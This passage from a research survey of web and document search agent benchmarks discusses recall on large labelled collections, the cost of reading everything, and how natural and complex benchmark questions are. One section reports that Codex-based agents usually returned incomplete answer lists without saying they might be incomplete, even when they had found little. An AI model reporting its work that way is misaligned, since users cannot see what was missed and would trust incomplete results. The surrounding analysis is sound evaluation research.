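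This is weak evidence that the two tests measure the same ability. Three of the four models come from one company, and a stronger model tends to do better on most tests. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, the same models would come first and last on both one time in twelve. Moonshot AI also lists BrowseComp scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol (90.4%) and GPT-5.5 (84.4%), but no DeepSearchQA scores for them, so the comparison leaves out the models most likely to rank differently on the two tests.

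The testing conditions differed too. Anthropic let Mythos 5 use up to ten million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, on each BrowseComp question. When the record of the model's work grew too long, the system condensed it so the model could continue. On DeepSearchQA, the limit was one million tokens and the record was not condensed. The scores might not match so closely if the token limits were equal. Moonshot AI explains how it ran BrowseComp but not how it ran DeepSearchQA.

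Comparisons that hold the model fixed better support the idea of a separate ability. Turali and colleagues ran their systems on the same model, and the one that was much better at finding a single obscure entity was worse on MoNaCo. DeepWideSearch allows a similar comparison within each question. With WebSailor, GPT-5 identified the hidden entity slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4 (74.3% vs. 70.9%), but its cell F1 was lower (26.0 vs. 32.9). Claude ran 23 searches per question and GPT-5 ran nine, which probably explains much of the difference in the tables.

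The two abilities are still related. Across the eight agent systems that Lan and colleagues tested, the share of entities identified correlates with cell F1 at about 0.67. Some correlation is inevitable, because a system that picks the wrong athlete will also fill in the wrong results.

Even a question with a single answer can require a broad search. On BrowseComp, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when it could hand work to other agents, and working in parallel saved the most time on the hardest questions. One likely reason is that several agents can check more candidates at once. BrowseComp therefore tests breadth as well as depth, and DeepSearchQA also tests both.

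DeepSearchQA contains both single-answer and set-answer prompts, so it could provide a cleaner comparison of the two without any new questions. If developers published separate results for each group from the same run, the tools, token limit and judge would be the same. The share of fully correct responses in each group would then show whether a model that leads on single answers also leads on complete lists.

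## Search agents on fully labelled collections

On the live web, nobody knows exactly how many correct answers an agent could have found. In a closed collection where every document is labelled as relevant or irrelevant to the question, researchers can count the relevant documents an agent missed, repeat the test on a smaller or larger part of the collection, and check the record of each run to see which documents the agent read.

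A closed collection isn't always fully labelled. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) supplies about 100,000 documents for BrowseComp's questions, so all agents search the same texts. People verified the documents that support each answer, which is much less work than labelling every document for every question.

### Ten searches in four fields

In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) built fully labelled collections by adapting datasets whose documents already had labels. Each task asks an agent to return every document that meets a condition. In the CLERC task, for example, the documents are passages from US court opinions with one citation blanked out, and the agent has to find all the passages that cited a particular case. The researchers kept relevant documents rare, at 3.7% to 8.4% of each collection.

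The researchers tested three agents. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. The agents could open files and write and run programs, but had no internet access. For each task, the researchers drew ten random samples, each containing half the collection, which gave 100 runs per agent. The table shows average recall for two of the agents.

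| Task | Documents in full collection | What to find | Recall, GPT-6.1 Sol | Recall, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 290,956 | Statements that the accompanying passage contradicts | 20.3 | 75.4 |
| HoVer | 7,248 | Claims that the accompanying articles do not support | 72.6 | 87.9 |
| FEVEROUS | 50,505 | Claims that the accompanying text or table refutes | 55.3 | 85.8 |
| Codeforces + CodeNet | 6,109 | Programs that failed a contest's tests | 65.1 | 95.6 |
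| CaseHOLD | 50,579 | Court opinions that misdescribe a cited case | 24.0 | 34.2 |
| CLERC | 60,139 | Passages that cited a given case | 51.7 | 77.2 |
| CUAD | 8,306 | Contract clauses of a given type | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| Evidence Inference | 8,162 | Trial results in which a treatment lowered an outcome | 78.0 | 97.2 |
| MedQA+ | 4,676 | Clinical notes that contain an error | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| BioDEX | 7,108 | Papers that report a given drug reaction | 74.6 | 78.1 |

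Both agents did well on CUAD and MedQA+, the shortest collections. Each has 0.6 to 0.7 million tokens, roughly as much as the models can take in at once.

### Rare answers and missed answers

Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a sample of 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant documents from each task, to find out whether the agents struggled with searching for documents or judging their relevance.

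| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on the small samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9 | 62.8 | 56.4 | 92.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 81.9 | 64.4 | 94.0 |

The best agent's F1 was about 30 points lower on the large collections than on the small samples. Because both precision and recall dropped, Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding all the relevant documents is much harder than recognising them. The drop in precision doesn't support this conclusion, because relevant documents were also far more common in the small samples.

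Suppose a judge reads every document and accepts 93% of the relevant ones and 7% of the irrelevant ones. If 50 of 100 documents are relevant, it accepts 46.5 relevant and 3.5 irrelevant documents on average, so its precision is 0.93. If only four of the 100 are relevant, it accepts 3.7 relevant and 6.7 irrelevant documents on average, and its precision falls to 0.36. Its F1 falls to 0.52, lower than any of the three agents scored, even though its error rates are the same.

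Labelling errors also lower measured precision more when relevant documents are rare. If 2% of the documents labelled irrelevant are in fact relevant, a perfect judge would have a measured precision of 0.98 on a balanced sample, but only 0.68 on a collection where 4% of documents are labelled relevant. Such errors seem to be common in MExAS. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Sol review 1,000 documents that the agents had returned but that were labelled irrelevant, and it judged the label wrong in 58.5% of cases. The share was 95% for HoVer and zero for CLERC, whose labels come directly from the original citations. The reviewing model agreed with the two OpenAI agents somewhat more often than with Opus 5.5, so it may share some of their mistakes. Even so, the true precision of all three agents is probably well above 65.

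Unlike precision, recall does not fall simply because relevant documents are rarer. A judge that recognises 93% of relevant documents will find 93% of them whether they make up half the collection or a twenty-fifth of it. Rarity can lower recall only by making the judge more cautious. The fall in GPT-6.1 Sol's recall from about 93% to 62.8% is therefore much better evidence of a failed search than the fall in precision.

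Lost precision accounts for most of Opus 5.5's drop in F1, while GPT-6.1 Sol's drop comes about equally from precision and recall. Opus 5.5's F1 would have been about 88 if it had kept its precision from the small samples and lost only recall, and about 74 if it had lost only precision. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the corresponding figures are 75 and 77.

On the large collections, Opus 5.5 also passed most of the reading to copies of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, because the researchers had restricted its helpers to that model to save money. Some of the lost recall may therefore be due to Haiku 5.5 being a weaker reader.

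### What happens as the collection grows

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each collection. The proportion of relevant documents stayed about the same, so their rarity can't explain any change in the agents' results between sizes.

GPT-6 Astra's average recall fell at every step, from 84.3 to 77.6, 70.9, 63.1 and 53.1. GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 80.0 on the smallest samples to 48.4 on the full collections. Opus 5.5's fell only from 84.2 to 81.2. Precision changed little for any of them, as expected when the proportion of relevant documents is constant.

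The two Codex agents did not read more as the collections grew. On the NLI task, GPT-6.1 Sol read most of the text in 4,510 documents when given a quarter of the collection, but in only 1,338 when given the whole collection. The three agents would have looked almost equally thorough on a benchmark with a small collection.

### Searching by rules and reading through helpers

The Codex agents mostly searched by writing programs. On the full NLI collection, GPT-6.1 Sol worked as follows:

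1. It printed 295 of the 290,956 records, each a statement with a passage.
2. It wrote rules to detect likely contradictions, such as a "not" in the statement but not in the passage, or two different dates.
3. It ran the rules on every record, looked at samples of the matches, and corrected rules that produced false matches.
4. It returned 3,260 records, of which 2,057 were correct. The full answer set has 11,638.

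The text of 98.9% of the records never reached the model. The rules still found many answers on their own, since those records included 1,523 of the 2,057 correct ones. But the rules missed any contradiction that their patterns didn't cover. In a FEVEROUS run, GPT-6 Astra searched for words in a claim that were absent from the evidence. This check missed a claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings, because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

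The programming task shows the same limitation. GPT-6.1 Sol ran each submitted program on the examples printed with its problem. Of the 305 programs the contest had rejected, 221 passed all these examples and failed only on hidden tests, and GPT-6.1 Sol missed 197 of those 221. Opus 5.5 had its helpers read every program and found 214 of the 221, but 207 of the 501 programs it returned had passed the contest's tests.

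When a Codex agent saw most of a relevant document, it returned that document 91% of the time. This is close to the 93% recall on the small samples and suggests that the agents missed relevant documents mainly because they didn't look at them. The 91% may overstate how well the agents would judge the rest of the collection, though, because their rules tended to bring up the most obvious cases.

Opus 5.5 used helper agents, or sub-agents, in 99 of its 100 runs. On the full NLI collection, it divided the records into 179 parts and had a sub-agent label every record in each part. The sub-agents marked 11,727 records as contradictions and another 5,161 as possible contradictions. Opus checked 30 of the possible contradictions, judged about 23 to be real, and included all 5,161. According to the dataset's labels, only 26.4% of these were real.

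That choice raised recall from 68.0 to 79.7 but lowered precision from 67.5 to 54.9, and F1 fell from about 68 to 65. At an F1 of 68, an extra answer is worth including if it has more than about a 34% chance of being right, so Opus's own estimate of 77% would have justified the choice. The choice may also have been better than its score, because some labels may be wrong.

Opus also gave its sub-agents wrong figures for how common the answers were. In one MedQA+ run, the figure was about half of the clinical notes, when only 3.8% contained an error. After two rounds of reading, its recall was 96.7 and its precision 50.6. Most of the notes it wrongly returned had been flagged in both rounds, so a second reading by the same model did little to correct the first.

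Reading everything doesn't guarantee high recall either. On a tenth of the CaseHOLD collection, Opus found only 41.5% of the answers, although its sub-agents read nearly all the documents. GPT-6.1 Sol found 53.6%, but read most of the text in only a quarter of the documents. The errors in this task are subtle, and the smaller model probably overlooked many.

### The cost of reading everything

As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program with no search strategy. It passes every document to GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, in batches of up to 20. The table gives the total cost of one run on each of the ten tasks, using half of each collection. The last column divides the number of tokens each system newly read or wrote by the number of tokens in the collection.

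| System | Precision | Recall | Cost | Tokens used, relative to collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna reading everything | 43.5 | 80.8 | $29 | 1.61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9 | 62.8 | $36 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 69.6 | $173 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 81.9 | $317 | 2.56 |

The baseline nearly matched Opus 5.5's recall at less than a tenth of the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol used far fewer new tokens than the baseline but still cost slightly more, because it is a more expensive model and repeatedly reprocessed its earlier work.

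The baseline's lists were less accurate. Its F1 was 54.5, just below GPT-6.1 Sol's 56.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check its answers, which would still cost much less than using Opus throughout. This check could remove wrong documents but couldn't recover the 19% of relevant ones that the baseline had rejected. The baseline also had an advantage over the agents, because its designers had already decided that it should read everything. That would be impossible with a collection as large as the web.

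### Do agents say that a search is incomplete?

A user can't see an agent's recall, so it matters whether the agent reports what it left unread. Zhang and colleagues checked the final message from all 300 runs on half-size collections.

| Agent | Said the result might be incomplete | Mentioned only a limitation of its method | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
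| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

In 184 of their 200 runs, the Codex agents gave no warning that their answers might be incomplete. The 16 warnings they gave could be precise, as when one agent reported that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". Fourteen came from the NLI task and two from FEVEROUS. None came from CaseHOLD, where the two agents found on average only 24% and 34% of the answers. Opus 5.5 found the most answers and also gave the most warnings, so a user who assumed that no warning meant a complete answer would have trusted the agents that found less.

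Zhang and colleagues call the Codex agents' behaviour misleading. That fairly describes the effect on a user, but the agents were asked only for an answer file, not for an account of how complete it was. The results therefore don't show what the agents would have said about its completeness if asked.

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can estimate how much of the relevant material they have found. The agents receive the summary of a Wikipedia article or a survey paper and write queries to find its other passages. Because the full set of passages is known, the researchers can compare each estimate with the true share. The best results were 42.5% of the passages for Wikipedia and 29.2% for the surveys, with models that are now fairly old. The models' raw estimates were biased, so the researchers measured the typical error on other examples and used it to put a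 margin around each estimate. The true share fell within the margin about 90% of the time, as intended. The margins show how uncertain the estimates are, but a wide margin would be of little use in deciding whether to keep searching.

Knowing what is missing also helps an agent search. When Kim and colleagues showed one model where the gaps in the article were, the share of passages it found rose from 41.0% to 57.6%. Real users can't supply this information. The test is also narrower than an ordinary search because the search tool returns only passages from the target document, so the agent never has to reject irrelevant text.

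People who review documents for court cases or medical studies have long faced the same problem. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) describes rules for deciding when reviewers have probably reached a target recall, such as 70%. Under one rule, reviewers find a few relevant documents by random sampling, then work through a ranked list until they have reached all of them. With three such documents, this rule achieved an average recall of 99.9% on a set of medical reviews and left almost half of the documents unread.

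GPT-6.1 Sol could also have used random sampling to find out that it was missing answers. On the full NLI collection, it rejected 287,696 records, of which 9,581, or about one in 30, were relevant. If it had read a random 300 of the rejected records, about as many as it printed at the start, it would have found roughly ten missed answers and could have estimated that thousands more remained.

A question can sometimes be answered without finding every relevant study. Fletcher and Stevenson also tested a rule that stops the search once there is enough evidence to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a medical test's false positive rate is below 10%. On average, the search stopped after finding 31% of the relevant studies, and the conclusion matched the one drawn from all the evidence 97% of the time.

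### Answers that share no words with the question

Zhang and colleagues mention several other recent benchmarks that ask for complete answer sets, including *Total Recall QA* (2026), an evaluation suite for deep research agents by Rafiee, Soudani and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues identify OBLIQ-Bench as especially close to their own work.

*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) covers what it calls oblique queries, where the property that makes a document relevant hardly shows in its wording. One query is for tweets that implicitly link rising energy costs to a distant war. In one relevant tweet, the writer complains about the price of dog food and asks whether the food is coming through the Strait of Hormuz.

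For the tweets, the researchers had GPT-5 describe the stance each one implied. They grouped similar descriptions and wrote a query for each group. They built the chat-log and maths tasks in a similar way. A model later judged the top results from several search systems, which added some missing answers. But nobody compared every document with every query, so these three tasks can't measure recall exactly, unlike MExAS. The other two tasks start from known answers: passages by the same author, and a single exchange from a congressional hearing.

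For each task, the table compares the best search system with GPT-5.2, which ranked a pool of several hundred documents guaranteed to contain the answers. The score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

| What to find | Documents | Relevant per query | Best search system | GPT-5.2 with the answers in its pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
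| Tweets that imply a stance | 72,122 | 16.6 | 0.226 | 0.478 |
| Chat logs with a type of error | 507,729 | 32.1 | 0.108 | 0.435 |
| Maths problems that need the same technique | 3,508 | 11.3 | 0.199 | 0.317 |
| Prose by the same author | 10,389 | 9.0 | 0.164 | 0.515 |
| A half-remembered exchange in Congress | 213,650 | 1.0 | 0.183 | 0.913 |

Tchuindjo and colleagues conclude that models can recognise relevant documents but search systems fail to find them. The congressional task strongly supports this. GPT-5.2 put the right passage in its top ten 95.7% of the time, while the best search system, an agent that searched four times, did so 18.5% of the time. But this task has only one answer per query. On the tasks with many answers, GPT-5.2's own scores were modest, and relevant documents were much more common in its pool than in the full collection. GPT-5 had also helped to create the labels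 for three of the tasks, so GPT-5.2, a closely related model, may agree with those labels more than a person would.

Searching more than once helped with the tweets but not with the prose, where an ordinary retriever scored 0.164 and the agent scored 0.061. The agent probably did worse because rewriting a passage as a search query keeps its topic but loses its style.

Training a retriever for these queries has closed only a little of the gap. In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) trained one on artificial queries of the same types, which raised the best score to 0.211 on prose and 0.281 on congressional hearings. On tweets and maths, it roughly matched or slightly beat the earlier agent. They designed the training around the benchmark's categories, so the method may help less with other kinds of hidden property.

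### Judging each document alone

MExAS tests breadth but very little depth. An agent can judge almost every document without consulting the others, and finding one relevant document doesn't reveal where to look for the next. HoVer's claims require combining facts from two to four Wikipedia articles, but those articles are already in the same file as the claim. Low recall on MExAS is therefore evidence about how thoroughly agents search, but little evidence about whether they can follow a chain of facts from one document to another.

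Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More Free Lunch* that a task is also harder when it requires comparing documents with one another. A system can find the year a company was founded by checking each of 100 documents once, but to find every pair of documents that contradict each other, it may have to check 4,950 pairs. MExAS's NLI task avoids this problem by placing each statement beside its passage. Comparing all 290,956 of its records with one another would take about 42 billion checks.

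This difficulty is different from needing more hops. Singhal and colleagues put HotpotQA in the easier group because a second hop adds only one more pass through the documents. They trained a small model separately on each of 22 tasks and increased the amount of text from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Average performance fell by 13% on tasks that need a fixed number of passes and by 40% on tasks that need more comparisons as the collection grows. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the collections in MExAS are far larger than 32,000 tokens. Still, the result suggests that a search agent could do well on MExAS by reading every document once, but fail when the answers depend on how documents relate to one another.

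## How natural and how complex the questions are

A benchmark can be hard for reasons that have little to do with what people want to know. Two research groups asked people to judge how natural benchmark questions seem, and one also compared how many pages and reasoning steps the questions need. Each group found that the dataset it had built compared well with others.

### Would anyone ask this question?

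Zhong and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: RoMQA, HotpotQA, QAMPARI and ComplexWebQuestions, an older set of multi-step questions. Crowd workers saw one question from each dataset, in random order, and rated how likely they would be to ask each one and how likely someone else would be. Three workers rated each question. On average, they rated RoMQA's questions significantly more natural than those from HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions.

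The researchers don't report a significant difference between RoMQA and QAMPARI, although the paper's summary suggests that RoMQA did better than all three. A small difference would not be surprising, because both datasets start from Wikidata and ask for things that meet a few conditions.

Zhong and colleagues point to odd questions in the other datasets, such as one about a university with more than 15,835 undergraduates. But their own random sample from RoMQA also includes an odd question, which asks for Chicago Bears linebackers who did not play for the Carolina Panthers.

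The ratings also depend on how familiar the worker is with the subject. A worker who has never heard of the composer S. Thaman is unlikely to ask which of his films a certain producer made, even if the question is worded naturally. A low rating can therefore mean that a question is obscure rather than contrived.

### Who seems to have written it?

Wolfson and colleagues thought that a general "naturalness" score would be too ambiguous. They had 18 graduate students, none of them authors of the paper, judge 900 questions, with 100 from each of nine benchmarks. The students didn't know where a question came from. For each one, they made two judgements:

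- whether an expert, an ordinary user or a rule-based program was most likely to have written it
- how likely it was, from 1 to 5, that the person asking already knew the answer.

The second judgement helps identify puzzles. One of the paper's examples is "Who is the sibling of the producer of Embedded in Baghdad?" Someone who wanted to know about the producer's family would probably use the producer's name.

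The researchers had classed four of the other eight benchmarks as natural (Natural Questions, DROP, Mintaka and FanOutQA) and four as partly machine-generated (HotpotQA, MuSiQue, QAMPARI and QUEST). The students' judgements largely matched this division, and MoNaCo came much closer to the natural group. The students attributed 20% of MoNaCo's questions to a program, 49% to experts and about 31% to ordinary users. For Natural Questions, the figures were 7%, 13% and about 80%. MoNaCo's questions seem human but not typical of ordinary users, which makes sense because its writers had imagined people such as a history professor.

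The artificial group contains two datasets with many answers per question and two with only one, so asking for many answers is not enough to make a question seem natural. How researchers produce the questions appears to matter more.

The study is small. Each student judged 50 questions, which works out to one judgement per question. A figure of 20% from 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap between MoNaCo and Natural Questions is probably real, but small differences between other benchmarks may not be. The students also worked in language processing and data management, so some may have recognised the style of well-known datasets.

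### Where the two studies agree and clash

Both studies found HotpotQA's questions less natural than those in the researchers' own dataset. The two studies are harder to reconcile on questions that people wrote from conditions chosen by a program. Zhong and colleagues describe RoMQA's questions as natural and human-written, but their conditions were chosen in much the same way as those for QUEST, which Wolfson and colleagues class as partly machine-generated. MoNaCo did not yet exist when Zhong and colleagues ran their study, and Wolfson and colleagues left RoMQA out of theirs, so neither study compares the two datasets directly.

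The studies also rate questions on different qualities. MoNaCo's question about whether left-wing parties are more likely to have women as leaders could easily pass for one written by a political scientist, but a typical crowd worker might say they would never ask it.

In each study, the makers of one dataset chose the criteria and the datasets to compare it with, so its good result is weaker evidence than an outside study would provide. The finding that QAMPARI is artificial is more credible, because Wolfson helped create QAMPARI and had no obvious reason to class it that way.

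### More pages, fewer steps

Wolfson and colleagues also compared how complex the questions are. They counted the Wikipedia pages each question needs and the steps in its decomposition, the kind of plan they used to collect MoNaCo's answers. The last column of the table shows how many different step patterns, such as "look up, look up, then compare", they found in 200 questions from each benchmark.

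| | Pages per question | Steps per question | Step patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 13 |
| HotpotQA | 2.0 | 2.2 | 36 |
| MuSiQue | 2.6 | 2.6 | 30 |
| FanOutQA | 7.0 | 3.2 | 40 |
| QUEST | 10.5 | 2.9 | 22 |
| QAMPARI | 13.0 | 1.6 | 11 |
| MoNaCo | 43.3 | 5.0 | 119 |

The average QAMPARI question needs five times as many pages as the average MuSiQue question, but one fewer step. A benchmark with more answers can therefore require less multi-hop reasoning, though MoNaCo questions need both the most pages and the most steps on average.

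People had already broken MoNaCo's questions into steps, but GPT-4o did this for the other benchmarks and so produced most of the step counts. Wolfson and colleagues acknowledge that a question can have several valid decompositions, some more detailed than others. They made sure that a single page could answer each of MoNaCo's intermediate questions. GPT-4o may not have divided the other questions as finely, which could explain part of MoNaCo's lead.

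The figures for QAMPARI and MuSiQue are easier to check. Amouyal and colleagues report that half of QAMPARI's evaluation questions use one relation and half combine two. Counting one step per relation gives an average of 1.5 steps, and adding a step to combine the lists in each intersection question gives 1.7, so QAMPARI's figure of 1.6 is plausible. Each hop in MuSiQue has its own paragraph, so the numbers of steps and pages should be about equal, and they are.

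Unlike hops, steps need not depend on one another. QUEST averages more steps than MuSiQue, even though a system can judge each of its answers from one article. An A ∩ B question counts as three steps (find one list, find the other, keep what they share), but neither search depends on the other. One MoNaCo question asks what percentage of musicians with hit singles were born outside the United States in each of three years. It has 22 steps, probably because the same few steps repeat for every year. Step counts therefore mix depth with breadth and overstate how much deeper MoNaCo is than MuSiQue.

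The page counts are approximate too. Those for QAMPARI and QUEST almost equal their average numbers of answers, which suggests that the researchers counted one page per answer. Some QAMPARI answers need two passages from different pages, so its true page count may be higher, which would widen the gap between its pages and its steps.

Natural Questions, which the students rated most natural, has the fewest steps and almost the fewest step patterns. Most of what people type into a search engine is simple, so a benchmark that copies it closely will contain little multi-hop reasoning. Complex questions can still be short. MoNaCo's questions average 14.5 words, compared with 15.7 for MuSiQue and 17.5 for HotpotQA. A multi-hop puzzle has to state each clue in its chain, while answering "What was the youngest team in the NBA in 2021?" takes hundreds of lookups that the question doesn't mention.

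### How often people ask for lists

Amouyal and colleagues concede that questions with many answers are rare among real user questions. They attribute this to the limits of existing systems, since people mostly ask what they expect a system to answer. Wolfson and colleagues similarly write that users avoid asking search engines time-consuming questions. Both papers cite Natural Questions, but that dataset's rule against answers spread over many paragraphs makes it weak evidence of how rare such questions are.

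An older search log suggests that people ask for lists when one page can supply them. *Qunits* (2009) examines 46,901 distinct queries that led users to the film site IMDb. At least 36% were just the name of a film or an actor. Another 20% asked for an attribute, as in "terminator cast", which calls for a list of names. Fewer than 2% had a more complex structure, such as "highest box office revenue". But the log includes only searches that ended on IMDb, so it leaves out questions that the site appeared unable to answer, which is the bias that Amouyal and colleagues describe.

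If they are right, people should ask more demanding questions as systems improve. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) compared queries to Semantic Scholar, a traditional academic search engine, with queries to two AI tools, PaperFinder (which returns a list of papers) and ScholarQA (which writes a report). A constraint is a condition such as a date range, and a relation is a connection between things named in the query.

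| Average per query | Semantic Scholar | PaperFinder | ScholarQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5.4 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| Constraints | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Relations | 1.20 | 2.17 | 2.68 |

The comparison fits the argument, but people with harder questions may be more likely to choose an AI tool. The change within Semantic Scholar partly avoids this problem. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of its queries with at least one constraint rose from 7% to 10%, and the average query grew from 4.8 words to over six. Haddad and colleagues suggest that AI tools raised people's expectations of search in general.

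Short keyword queries were still the most common style on both AI tools, and experienced users kept writing them. Someone who asks for papers on a topic is asking for a list, but the researchers did not count how many people wanted a complete one.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider public, with 24,069 conversations from a site where people compare AI models that can search the web. Looking up a fact was the main purpose of only 19.3% of prompts. The researchers also had a language model check 100 of these prompts and 100 BrowseComp questions for particular features.

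| Feature | Real prompts | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Needs clues from several sources | 36% | 92% |
| Limits the answer by date or place | 25% | 99% |
| Reads like a puzzle | 3% | 80% |

People often need information from several sources, but they rarely phrase their questions as puzzles. This supports the criticism that puzzle-like benchmarks are artificial. It is weaker evidence about list questions, because the researchers had no category for them. They put "List the key functions of the U.S. Congress" under information synthesis, along with requests for summaries. In addition, some users of a site for comparing models were probably testing the models rather than looking for information they needed.

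Two other studies found mostly fact-seeking requests, but neither is good evidence about demand for lists. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million searches by AI agents. Of the sessions they labelled, all with two to ten searches, 88.6% sought facts and 7.4% required reasoning. But fact-seeking sessions averaged four searches, which could be four hops towards one answer or four items on a list. The searches also came from only 558 internet addresses, about 26,000 each, so many were probably automated runs rather than requests from individual people. *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety* (2026) classifies 76% of 75 information requests to an AI assistant as simple "factoid" questions, but the sample is small and the category is broad enough to include "How does merge sorting work?"

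Benchmark makers disagree about how common complex requests are. Wong and colleagues say that real users commonly need to collect large amounts of information, but they don't say what share of queries involve this. *LocalSearchBench* (2025), a benchmark about local shops and services, reports that complex scenarios are underrepresented in natural logs. Its annotators therefore took single-hop questions, mostly from real users, and added two to four reasoning parts to each.

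None of these studies counts requests for a complete list whose items are spread over many pages. Such requests may be rare in search logs, but nobody has shown how common they are among people who use capable search agents. The argument that people hold back such requests is plausible and has some support from Semantic Scholar, but logs can't show questions that people never ask. A better test would label requests for complete lists in one search agent's logs and check whether their share rises after the agent improves.

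How often people ask a question is also a poor guide to its importance. Amouyal and colleagues give the example of asking which drugs are effective against skin cancer. Few people may ask for the full list, but an omission could matter a great deal to those who do.

### What artificial questions are good for

Real questions differ in many ways at once. If a system fails on one with 20 answers, three hops and an obscure subject, the failure alone doesn't show which of these caused it. Researchers who generate questions can vary one property and hold the others fixed.

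*Setoka* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants that search a user's own records, uses this method to separate depth from the number of answers. A program generates the questions from templates, and deeper questions require following links through more types of record. Without careful selection, the deeper questions could also tend to have fewer valid answers or older evidence. *Setoka* therefore groups the questions and selects from each group so that these other properties match the average for the whole collection. A lower score on the deeper questions is then more likely to come from depth itself.

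QAMPARI lacks this control, since its questions with an extra hop also tend to have shorter answer lists. Its questions are artificial enough to make such control possible, but they were not designed for that comparison.

Generated questions can also help locate an error. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) introduces 200 questions of two to six hops, worded so that they don't hint at the path to the answer. Because the researchers know the intended chain, they can check whether a system failed to find the first fact, went wrong at an intermediate step or combined the facts incorrectly. RoMQA's groups of related questions can show which changed condition causes a mistake.

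These advantages hold even if people wouldn't ask the questions, as long as the questions test the intended skill. The shortcut experiments on HotpotQA showed that a question designed to take two hops may need only one. Even a well-controlled test can't show how often users will run into the weakness it finds.
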